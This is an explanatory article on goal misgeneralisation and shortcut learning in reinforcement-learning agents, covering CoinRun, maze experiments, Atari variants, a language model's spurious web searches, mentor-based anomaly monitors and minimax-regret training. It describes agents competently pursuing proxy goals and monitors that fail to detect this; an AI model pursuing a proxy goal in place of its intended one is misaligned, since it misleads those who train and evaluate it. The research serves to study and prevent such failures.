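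A CoinRun level ends in a wall, so either "go to the wall" or "run to the right" could explain the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested which explanation fit by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and passed through it every time. PPO also trains a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the policy's learning. These estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training run had produced one proxy goal in the policy, running right, and another in the critic, reaching the wall.

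Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more such levels reduced it further. If Armstrong's success rate applies to these levels, an agent that always ran to the right would miss about two-fifths of the coins in 2% of its levels. Its training success would fall by less than one percentage point, which a developer would hardly notice on a training curve. Shah and colleagues placed coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent still learned to collect them anywhere. If levels with unusual coin positions are even rarer, they may need extra weight in training, which is the idea behind *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

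### Corners and colours

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. The trained agent then went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

Exceptions helped less here than in CoinRun. Test performance improved as the experimenters widened the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This is probably because the corner is still a good place to start looking. The mouse arrives close to the cheese and needs only a short search, so it loses little with each exception. In the formula, ε is large but d is small.

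Another maze experiment removed position as a cue by placing the goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random during training. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and traced their choice of a yellow gem over a red line to an accident of how they had learned to detect yellow, rather than to a preference for colour over shape. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on the green grid can hardly detect a red line, so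 it goes to the yellow gem. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line instead. Others still chose the gem, although the agents' training runs differed only in their random seed.

This explanation is incomplete. How strongly an agent chose green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The graphics may also have contributed to the original 89%. When the game shrank its images for the network, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

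Some agents behaved in ways that almost none of the others did. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. Even careful testing of one agent may therefore not show how another agent trained with the same code will behave.

### Why training favours the shortcut

When two rules earn the same reward, training tends to find the simpler one. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gave image classifiers several cues that predicted the right label equally well. The networks picked up the cues in a fairly regular order, such as colour before orientation. According to the paper, many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple cue than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple one.

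A network can learn a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it from the input. Networks relied on the more available of two equally predictive features, and they favoured a shortcut over a more predictive feature when the shortcut was four times as available. In CoinRun, the agent has to find a small coin against changing scenery, while running right takes much the same button presses in every level.

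Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account of when more data should help. They treat learning as compression. The learner looks for the rule that minimises

(length of the rule) + (length of the corrections needed to reproduce the data).

In an invented example, "run right" takes 100 bits to describe and "go to the coin" takes 400. The coin is somewhere unusual in 2% of levels, and correcting the simple rule takes 10 bits each time, or 0.2 bits per level on average. After 300/0.2 = 1,500 levels, the simple rule and its corrections take more bits in total than the longer rule. If the coin is never anywhere unusual, the simple rule always takes fewer. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. Their theory covers supervised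 learning, where the data do not depend on what the learner does, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

Another reason agents that learn from reward pick up proxy goals is that a proxy can provide feedback more often. In Langosco's game Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

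Even in training, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for opening chests. The agent still learned to collect keys, probably because keys come earlier and more often than chests.

Agents can also learn a wrong goal when training episodes are too short to include the situations where that goal fails. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, agents gain 1 point for each apple and lose 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless they are carrying a shield, which destroys the monster. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so shields were almost always useful. When agents trained on these episodes were tested for 200 steps, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

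### Habits that create their own shortcuts

Training scenes can contain misleading cues that nobody planted. A cue may be part of the game itself. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can watch the paddle instead. An agent's own behaviour can also create such cues. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding, in which a policy produces correlations that hold only along the paths it usually takes.

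Their main example is a small gridworld, the Frozen T-Maze. A trained agent comes to rely on a false cue as follows:

1. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal, which then disappears. It has to walk to the right and reach the goal of the same colour. The correct goal earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 1 point, and every step costs 0.1.
2. Early in training, the agent wanders. It may be in the upper or the lower part of the maze after either signal, so it needs to remember the signal to choose the right goal.
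3. Later it settles on the shortest routes. After a green signal it always goes up first, and after a purple signal it always goes down.
4. Its position now reveals the signal. The network can stop using its record of the signal without losing any reward.
5. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle pushes the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the other way round. The agent now relies on its position and can no longer tell which goal is correct.

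Suau and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, a notation from the study of causes. Let L be the agent's location and R its reward, leaving out the cost of steps. Along the agent's usual paths,

R given L = green goal is always +1.

If something puts the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal,

R given do(L = green goal) is +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

The first statement is a correlation produced by the policy itself, while the second describes how the maze works. Every position the ice forces the agent into was also reachable in the original maze, so the agent failed on alternative routes through a familiar environment.

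In results averaged over ten seeds, agents trained with PPO improved in the icy maze at first, then got worse as they settled into their habits. PPO learns only from what its current policy does, so once the agent stops exploring, its training data no longer includes evidence against the habit. DQN learns from stored past experience, and it kept solving both versions of the maze when it could store 100,000 steps. When it stored only the latest 10,000, its performance on the ice also declined.

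Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze but was not enough in Key2Door, a corridor in which the agent picks up a key near one end and opens a door at the other. During training, the agent always had the key by the time it approached the door, so it treated being near the door as a sign that it had the key. It failed when the test started it near the door without one. A few random steps seldom take an agent the length of a corridor. Starting some training episodes near the door would break the correlation more directly, much as Explore-Go does by starting training from unusual places.

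Suau and colleagues designed these gridworlds to illustrate the theory, and leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic tasks.

### How earlier goals persist

Developers often train an agent on one task and then on another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent pursues the goal it trained on last. They used 8 by 8 mazes, where the goal was an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape, then further trained eight copies of each, one on each of eight goals. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

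Each agent then entered mazes containing two objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. It had 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They first checked whether each agent's choices fitted a consistent ranking. For each agent, they scored every object using three-quarters of the pairs, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results, and used the scores to predict the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, the object with the higher score was the one the agent reached more often in 89.7% of cases. This average also covers 190 further agents that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so this consistency was not guaranteed.

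Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, the reverse of Langosco's result with the yellow line. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The two experiments differed in network, image size and objects, and the goals here did not include yellow, the mixed colour behind much of the earlier result. Neither experiment supports a general rule about colour and shape.

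An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent learned much less about the new shape than it would have without the first stage.

To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a small model of how preferences change during training, which they call latent policy gradients. It simulates an imaginary learner with ten adjustable numbers in place of the real network's 4.8 million:

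1. Describe each object by its colour and shape.
2. Use the ten numbers, w, to calculate a value v for each object. In the simplest version, each number belongs to one feature, and an object's value is the sum for its two features.
3. Turn values into choices. If the maze contains one object, the learner reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the more valuable one is the more likely choice.
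4. For the first training stage, adjust w in small steps so that the learner reaches that stage's goal more often. A term that rewards randomness stops the goal's value from growing beyond a fixed target.
5. Start the second stage from the numbers the first stage left behind, and repeat step 4 with the new goal.
6. Use the final numbers to predict the choice between any two objects.

A hypothetical example shows why training history matters. Suppose all the numbers start at 0, the agent learns both features of a goal equally fast, and training continues until the goal's two numbers add up to the target value of 2.

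| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the numbers for blue and diamond persist because nothing in the later training lowers them. In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds the remaining 1 point, split equally between red and cross, so cross ends up with 0.5, half of what it would have had from training on a red cross alone. The red diamond now has a value of 2.5, compared with 2 for the red cross, so this learner would prefer its old goal to its latest one.

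In the full model, agents can learn features at different speeds, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young describe these effects with a saliency matrix, a table of numbers that is the same for every agent. They fitted its entries to the observed choices. According to the fitted values, training an agent from scratch on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red objects.

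The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut cases when Brown and Young counted reaching neither object as a third possible outcome, and in 79.0% when they excluded episodes where the agent reached neither. The second figure is more comparable to the 89.7% for scores fitted to each agent's own choices, although the model's task is harder because it predicts those choices from the agent's training history alone.

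The full model was right in 79.0% of cases. A simplified version that used only the last training stage was right in 71.7%, and one that used both goals but ignored their order was right in 78.6%. Across all the agents, the goals they had trained on mattered far more than the order, although order can matter a lot for a particular pair of goals that share a feature.

### From small mazes to large models

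In small mazes, researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They have established that an agent can learn to competently pursue the wrong goal even with a correct reward and a practically unlimited supply of levels. They have also shown how this happens, and a mechanism such as ε = 0 does not depend on the size of the network.

These examples cannot show how often large models learn shortcuts or wrong goals. Shah and colleagues point out that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure, so they give little information about its frequency. The maze experiments also cannot show which shortcut a large model would learn, since two of them gave conflicting results even for colour and shape. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one algorithm and one seed per training history. All these networks also started from random weights, whereas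 a large pretrained model already has many associations before training with reward begins.

An experiment with a language model suggests that those associations matter. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical ones. The model could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a label from a web index. When Yang and colleagues then put the tag on school mathematics problems, where searching is no use, the rate of searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed most of the effect.

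When Yang and colleagues instead attached tags that resembled computer code to factual questions, the tags had almost no such effect, although they accompanied searching just as reliably. A tag's existing meaning for the model evidently influenced whether it became a shortcut. A maze network trained from scratch has no such prior meanings.

The model's skill also appeared to matter. Code-like tags on the mathematical questions led to few needless Python calls on factual ones. During training, the model had become much better at the factual questions but hardly any better at the mathematical ones. This fits the argument that an agent must learn a skill before it can misapply it, though the two kinds of question also differ in other ways.

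Exceptions also worked in the language model, but it took more of them than in CoinRun. Another cue was an instruction to put the final answer inside tags. When a tenth of the questions with this cue were mathematical, its effect on searching was still 12 percentage points on harder mathematical problems. The effect disappeared when the share reached 30%. A needless search often leaves the answer correct, so each exception may have done little to discourage searching. Training was also short, at about two passes through the questions. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold could shift with another seed.

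## Testing a trained agent for shortcuts

Held-out levels from the same generator can't expose a shortcut that works in all of them. To find one, an experimenter has to break the regularity on purpose and see whether the agent's behaviour changes:

1. List the cues that accompany reward in the training scenes. In CoinRun, these include the right-hand wall as well as the coin.
2. Change one cue and leave the rest of the scene alone, so that the task stays as easy as before or becomes easier.
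3. Check that the changed task really is no harder, by having people try both versions or by training a new agent on the changed one.
4. Run the frozen agent on the same scenes with and without the change, watch recordings of its failures, and sort them into capability failures and goal misgeneralisation.
5. Compare its results with those of an agent that cannot see the true goal, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.
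6. Repeat the test on agents from several training runs.

Changing only one cue is hard, because the change can also alter something else that matters. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls this kind of change "fat-hand". Moving CoinRun's coin onto a high ledge, for instance, changes both its position and the jump needed to reach it. The paper recommends changing the game's internal state and letting the game draw the new picture, because editing the pixels directly can produce images that the game would never show.

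The number of training runs matters because agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different shortcuts. If a fifth of training runs produce a particular shortcut, an experimenter who tests three agents has a 51% chance (0.8³) of missing it. With 14 agents, the chance falls to 4%.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of more than 0.99 between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore work out the ball's height by looking at the opponent's paddle. The paddle may be easier to follow than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

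Researchers noticed the shortcut in SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

To check this, the experimenters made two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In the other, called "lazy enemy", the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball. The agent can still see the ball in both versions, so it has all the information it needs to play. With the opponent invisible, SCoBots and ordinary image-based agents both dropped to about the level of random play.

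Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects that SCoBots receive. Without this information, the agents played well in both the ordinary game and the invisible-opponent version, mainly by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. This is good evidence that the opponent's paddle was causing the failure.

Replacing pictures with a list of objects does not by itself remove the shortcut, because the list still includes the heights of both the paddle and the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes the same correlation affecting a program that infers a game's rules from recordings. The program produced the rule that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed, because this simple rule fits nearly all the recorded play. The paper suggests letting the program change the ball's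 speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes as the rule predicts.

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, did not reveal the Pong shortcut. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. One method blurs a small region of the screen and measures how much the network's preferences among actions change. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed consistent with sensible play. A map can show that the opponent's paddle affects the output without showing how the agent uses it.

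Researchers have often read too much into importance maps. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence, and found more direct experimental support for only three. One popular claim is that agents playing Breakout learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. The map for one agent highlighted the tunnel, but when the experimenters mirrored the bricks, moving the tunnel to the other side, the highlight did not move with it in the same way. The map is therefore weak evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. Testing the claim conclusively would require a record of where the agent sends the ball. Importance maps are more useful for suggesting cues to test.

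### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, to find out whether Pong is an unusual case. HackAtari overwrites values in the game's memory during play. To create the lazy enemy in Pong, for example, it keeps resetting the enemy's paddle to its previous height while the ball travels towards the agent. Most of the changes make the game simpler, so that a harder task can't explain a lower score.

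The study tested six image-based algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. After training on 200 million frames of the original games, the agents played 32 variants of 17 games for 30 episodes each, without further training.

People also played 15 of the games, each with one variant. The researchers recruited 160 participants online and kept the data from 128, excluding those who had technical problems, stopped playing or did not finish. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played its variant for 15. The table shows scores before and after the change in seven of these games.

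| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Freeway: cars do not move | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Frostbite: ice floes are still and aligned | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
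| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People's average scores rose on the variants of 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. All six algorithms did much worse on the variants overall. Even IMPALA, the most robust, lost more than half its score in 10 games.

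To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change:

PC = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

M is the player's score, and R is the score of random play in the same version. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. DQN scored 39.6 points above random play in the original and 5.6 points above it in the variant, a change of −86%. People scored 5.4 points above random play in the original and 8.4 points above it in the variant, a change of +55%.

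These percentages compare each player only with its own earlier score. In the changed game, DQN was less than 3 points behind the people, while IMPALA was about 18 points ahead of them. IMPALA's average across all the variants was also above that of professional game testers, whose scores come from the original games. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, IMPALA lost three-quarters of its score but still scored 76 points, compared with 30.5 for the testers.

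Performance dropped less for agents that received objects instead of raw images. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20% overall, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Changes of colour had little effect on object-based agents, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores. In Freeway, for instance, two PPO agents that received objects as masks, or cut-out shapes, scored 0 when the cars were stopped.

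The same two kinds of agent scored 12 against the lazy enemy in Pong, while the ordinary PPO agent scored −15. The masks still show the opponent's paddle, so these agents could still have used the shortcut. Perhaps they relied on it less because a mask makes the small ball easier to find, but the study did not test this.

### Could unfamiliar images explain the drop?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. However, a network that has never seen a red boxer may fail to recognise one, and that perceptual failure would not show that the agent had learned to follow a misleading cue such as the opponent's paddle.

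The human results answer a different objection, that the variants are harder. They can't rule out unfamiliar images as the cause, because people already know that a boxer in a red shirt is still a boxer, whereas the networks started from random weights and had seen only one colour scheme.

The human comparison also has weaknesses. Everyone played the original game first, so practice may have raised scores on the variant. Having half the participants play the variant first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the change. Only eight or nine people played each game. In Pong, the 95% intervals for people's average scores overlap heavily (−18 to −10 for the original and −17 to −6 for the variant). The evidence is stronger in Freeway, where people's scores doubled and the intervals are far apart.

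Some of the drops are partly the fault of the training reward and do not have to involve a coincidental cue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo. But Delfosse and colleagues explain that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward in total, so agents tend to stay there. Once the monkeys are gone, an agent that has hardly practised climbing earns nothing.

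Results from a single variant can also mislead. HackAtari has two Freeway variants in which all the cars stand still, one of them labelled "edge". MDQN, a version of DQN, scored 40 in the edge variant and 0.4 in the other, while IMPALA scored 11 and 35. An experimenter who tested only one variant would therefore reach a conclusion about which algorithm copes better with stationary cars that the other variant would reverse.

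The evidence that agents learn a shortcut is strongest in Pong. SCoBots receive coordinates instead of images, so an unfamiliar picture cannot confuse them, and removing the opponent from their inputs fixed the problem. For agents that see images, an experimenter could hold the opponent's paddle at several heights. If the agent uses that paddle to locate the ball, it should move its own paddle too high when the opponent's is high and too low when the opponent's is low. If the unfamiliar picture merely confuses the agent, its errors should not depend on the height of the opponent's paddle. This test would also help distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralisation, which is not possible from the published scores.

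A second control is to make an equally unfamiliar change that leaves every useful cue intact, such as recolouring the score display. If the agent's performance drops just as much, the unfamiliar picture is probably the cause.

Training a new agent on the variant shows what score the algorithm can reach there. Farebrother and colleagues did this with Space Invaders. Such training used to take many hours per game. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run directly on a graphics processor. A PPO agent that sees images can now complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one processor of this kind.

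They also tested PPO agents on altered versions of 15 of these games, and the agents again did worse on most of them. But they warn that some alterations change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. They recommend reporting changes to the game's appearance, dynamics and rewards separately, and separating simplified variants from harder ones.

### An irrelevant tag and a search tool

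Changing one cue is easier with a language model, because the experimenter can add a few words to a question and leave the rest alone. In the *Spurious Tool Use* experiments, training had tied an irrelevant cue to factual questions, which the model usually answered by searching the web. Yang and colleagues then gave it each mathematical test question twice, once with the cue and once without, and measured

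ΔSearch = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without it).

Both versions contain the same question, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. The control is the same test on a model trained on questions without the cue. The table gives ΔSearch in percentage points for school mathematics and for harder problems.

| Cue | Test questions | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue | Cue and penalty |
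|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | School | +1.4 | +39.2 | 0.0 |
| Web-index tag | Harder | −0.3 | +19.9 | 0.0 |
| "Reference" tag | School | +1.4 | +20.1 | +0.1 |
| "Reference" tag | Harder | +1.0 | +7.7 | +0.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | School | +1.8 | +9.5 | +0.3 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | Harder | +1.5 | +21.7 | 0.0 |

The control rules out the possibility that the tags would have prompted searches anyway. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation, because the cue appeared throughout training and the model responded with one particular wrong action.

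The instruction to put the answer in tags also lowered accuracy in school mathematics, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Needless searches became only 9.5 points more common, so even if every extra one had spoiled an answer, they wouldn't account for the whole 11.8-point drop. The instruction must also have affected the model's answers in some other way.

The last column of the table shows the effect of a remedy, a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. During training, a second language model judged whether the question could be answered correctly without each call. Each call it judged unnecessary reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, the cue's effect almost disappeared, and accuracy in mathematics was about as high as after training without the cue.

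Developers can use the penalty without knowing which cue is misleading the agent, which is a clear advantage over removing the opponent from Pong. They do have to define what counts as an unnecessary call, and the judge has to apply that definition reliably. The penalty also reduced searches on mathematical questions without the cue almost to zero. Yang and colleagues report results for the penalty only in mathematics, so it is unclear whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

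### Looking for warning signs inside the agent

These tests depend on someone thinking of the right cue to change. It would be safer if the agent could detect an unfamiliar situation and ask for help before making a mistake. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this with a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right. The mentor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, which chose the next action whenever the first agent asked for help.

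In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure, for example when even its most probable action had an unusually low probability. The experimenters set the threshold for a low probability using the probabilities recorded in the ordinary game. Across 1,000 levels with moved coins, the agent collected more coins by asking for help than by never asking. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

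They then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags anything unusual. It worked better on the activity in the network's second-to-last layer than on the raw screen, where the coin takes up only a few pixels. But it still did no better than asking the mentor for help at random moments. Random requests also clearly beat the methods based on the agent's uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because many come early in the level, when the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin.

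To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two more networks on levels with moved coins to decide when the agent should ask for help. A developer who doesn't know what will change couldn't do this, but it sets a benchmark. Both networks did far better than random requests. With the network that received the screen as input, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the network that received only the agent's internal activity, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins in that network's training levels were.

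Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. Running to the right had always earned the reward, so training did little to make the network track the coin. If so, a monitor that uses only this internal state could not detect that the coin had moved. The evidence is indirect, since the second network might have had information about the coin but relied on ledges because they were more useful, and an earlier layer might still represent the coin. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer's activity would be a more direct test.

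## Choosing training scenes that make shortcuts fail

Training discourages a shortcut only in distinguishing scenes, where pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. If a mouse has learned to run to the top left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there, a maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing scene.

Developers can get distinguishing scenes in three ways:

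- **Adding them by hand.** Langosco and colleagues did this when they placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels. Someone has to notice the shortcut first.
- **Searching for them automatically.** A program looks for scenes where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. Nobody has to know the shortcut, but the program needs a way to generate scenes and to estimate that best return.
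- **Altering copies of each scene.** The agent's solution has to work in every copy. This suits tasks such as database queries, where a computer can work out the right answer for each copy.

### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove two theorems about when a proxy goal can survive training. They call a scene non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. A scene is distinguishing by a margin d if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than d short of the best return for the intended goal. The definition requires only one such policy because policies that are optimal for the proxy goal can behave differently. For example, a mouse that only has to reach the corner might stay there, or wander off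 and happen to find the cheese.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that distinguishing scenes make up a share α of training and a share β of deployment. All the other scenes are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorem on average return accepts any policy whose average training return is within a tolerance δ of the best possible. If α ≤ δ, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than β · d there. The proof constructs one:

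1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and, in distinguishing scenes, does so in a way that costs more than d.
2. In non-distinguishing scenes, this policy loses nothing.
3. In distinguishing training scenes, it loses at most 1, the full range of returns. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment, it loses more than d in a share β of scenes, or more than β · d on average.

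For example, if 1% of training scenes are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02, the proxy policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment scenes are distinguishing and the policy loses at least 0.8 on each, its average loss in deployment is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy. Whether it does also depends on which goal the network learns more easily. In one of the paper's games, Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish in most training mazes, but the two are apart in the test mazes. The network normally receives the dish's position in six input grids and the cheese's position in only one, which makes the dish the easier cue. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the dish's grids to one, ordinary training worked fairly well even when very few training mazes separated the cheese from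 the dish.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

The other theorem concerns a different training objective. Regret is the return an optimal policy would get in a scene minus the return the agent gets there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret in its worst scene is as small as possible:

minimise over π the value of max over c of Regret(π, c),

where c runs over every scene the generator can produce. Suppose that a policy's worst-case regret is within δ of the lowest achievable. The theorem says that its average return is then within δ of the best possible for any mixture of those scenes.

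An agent that can see which scene it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An acceptable policy therefore has a regret of at most δ in its worst scene, and its average regret can't be higher than that. In the example, the proxy policy has a regret of at least 0.8 in a distinguishing scene, so it fails the 0.02 standard no matter how rare such scenes are. A policy that meets the standard has a regret of at most 0.02 in deployment, compared with at least 0.72 for the proxy policy.

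Conversely, a policy that stays within δ of the best return under every possible mixture of scenes must have a worst-case regret of at most δ. Such a policy would meet the minimax-regret standard even if another training method found it.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. For example, when the reward lies down one of two identical corridors and the agent gets one try, any policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two versions of the scene. Minimax-regret training can then leave regret as high as 0.5 in every other scene, including mazes where the cheese is in plain view. The paper suggests that a refined objective could address this by continuing to reduce regret in the remaining scenes.

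Training on the scenes with the lowest return fails because the lowest returns come from mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and no policy can learn anything there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this approach, they found that for most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the program selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. Selecting for high regret avoids unsolvable mazes because even an optimal policy earns nothing in them, so their regret is zero.

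### Searching for high-regret scenes

No program can check every possible maze, so practical methods approximate the ideal by searching while the agent trains. This approach is called regret-based environment design. One of its methods, ACCEL, works roughly as follows:

1. Generate a batch of new levels, run the current agent on them without training it, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments.
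3. On about half of the rounds, train the agent on levels from the store instead, favouring those with high regret, and update their estimates.
4. Make small random changes to the levels just used for training, such as adding a wall, and store the edited versions if their estimated regret is high.

A simpler method, robust prioritised level replay, leaves out the edits. If the agent has learned to run to the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Those mazes accumulate in the store and the agent trains on them more often, until running to the corner is no longer a good strategy.

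Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both methods with domain randomisation, which draws training levels from a fixed distribution. They used Cheese on a Dish and two other gridworlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese lies in the top left corner of most training mazes. In Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing training levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%. All test levels came from the distinguishing generator.

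Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The search methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked at 1%, and some worked at lower percentages. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal in the test levels, so their failures were goal misgeneralisation rather than capability failures.

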